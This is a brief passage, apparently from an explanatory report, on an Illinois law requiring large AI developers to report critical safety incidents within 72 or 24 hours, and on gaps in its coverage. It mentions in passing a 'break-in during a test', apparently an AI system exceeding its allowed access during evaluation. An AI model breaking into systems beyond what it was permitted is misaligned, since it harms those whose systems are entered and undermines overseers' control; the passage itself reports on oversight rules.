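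Some of this reporting may become a legal duty. From 2028, an Illinois law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Whether a break-in during a test counts as a critical safety incident will depend on how the state applies the law. The revenue threshold could also exempt a smaller testing company, even when it is the first to learn of an incident.
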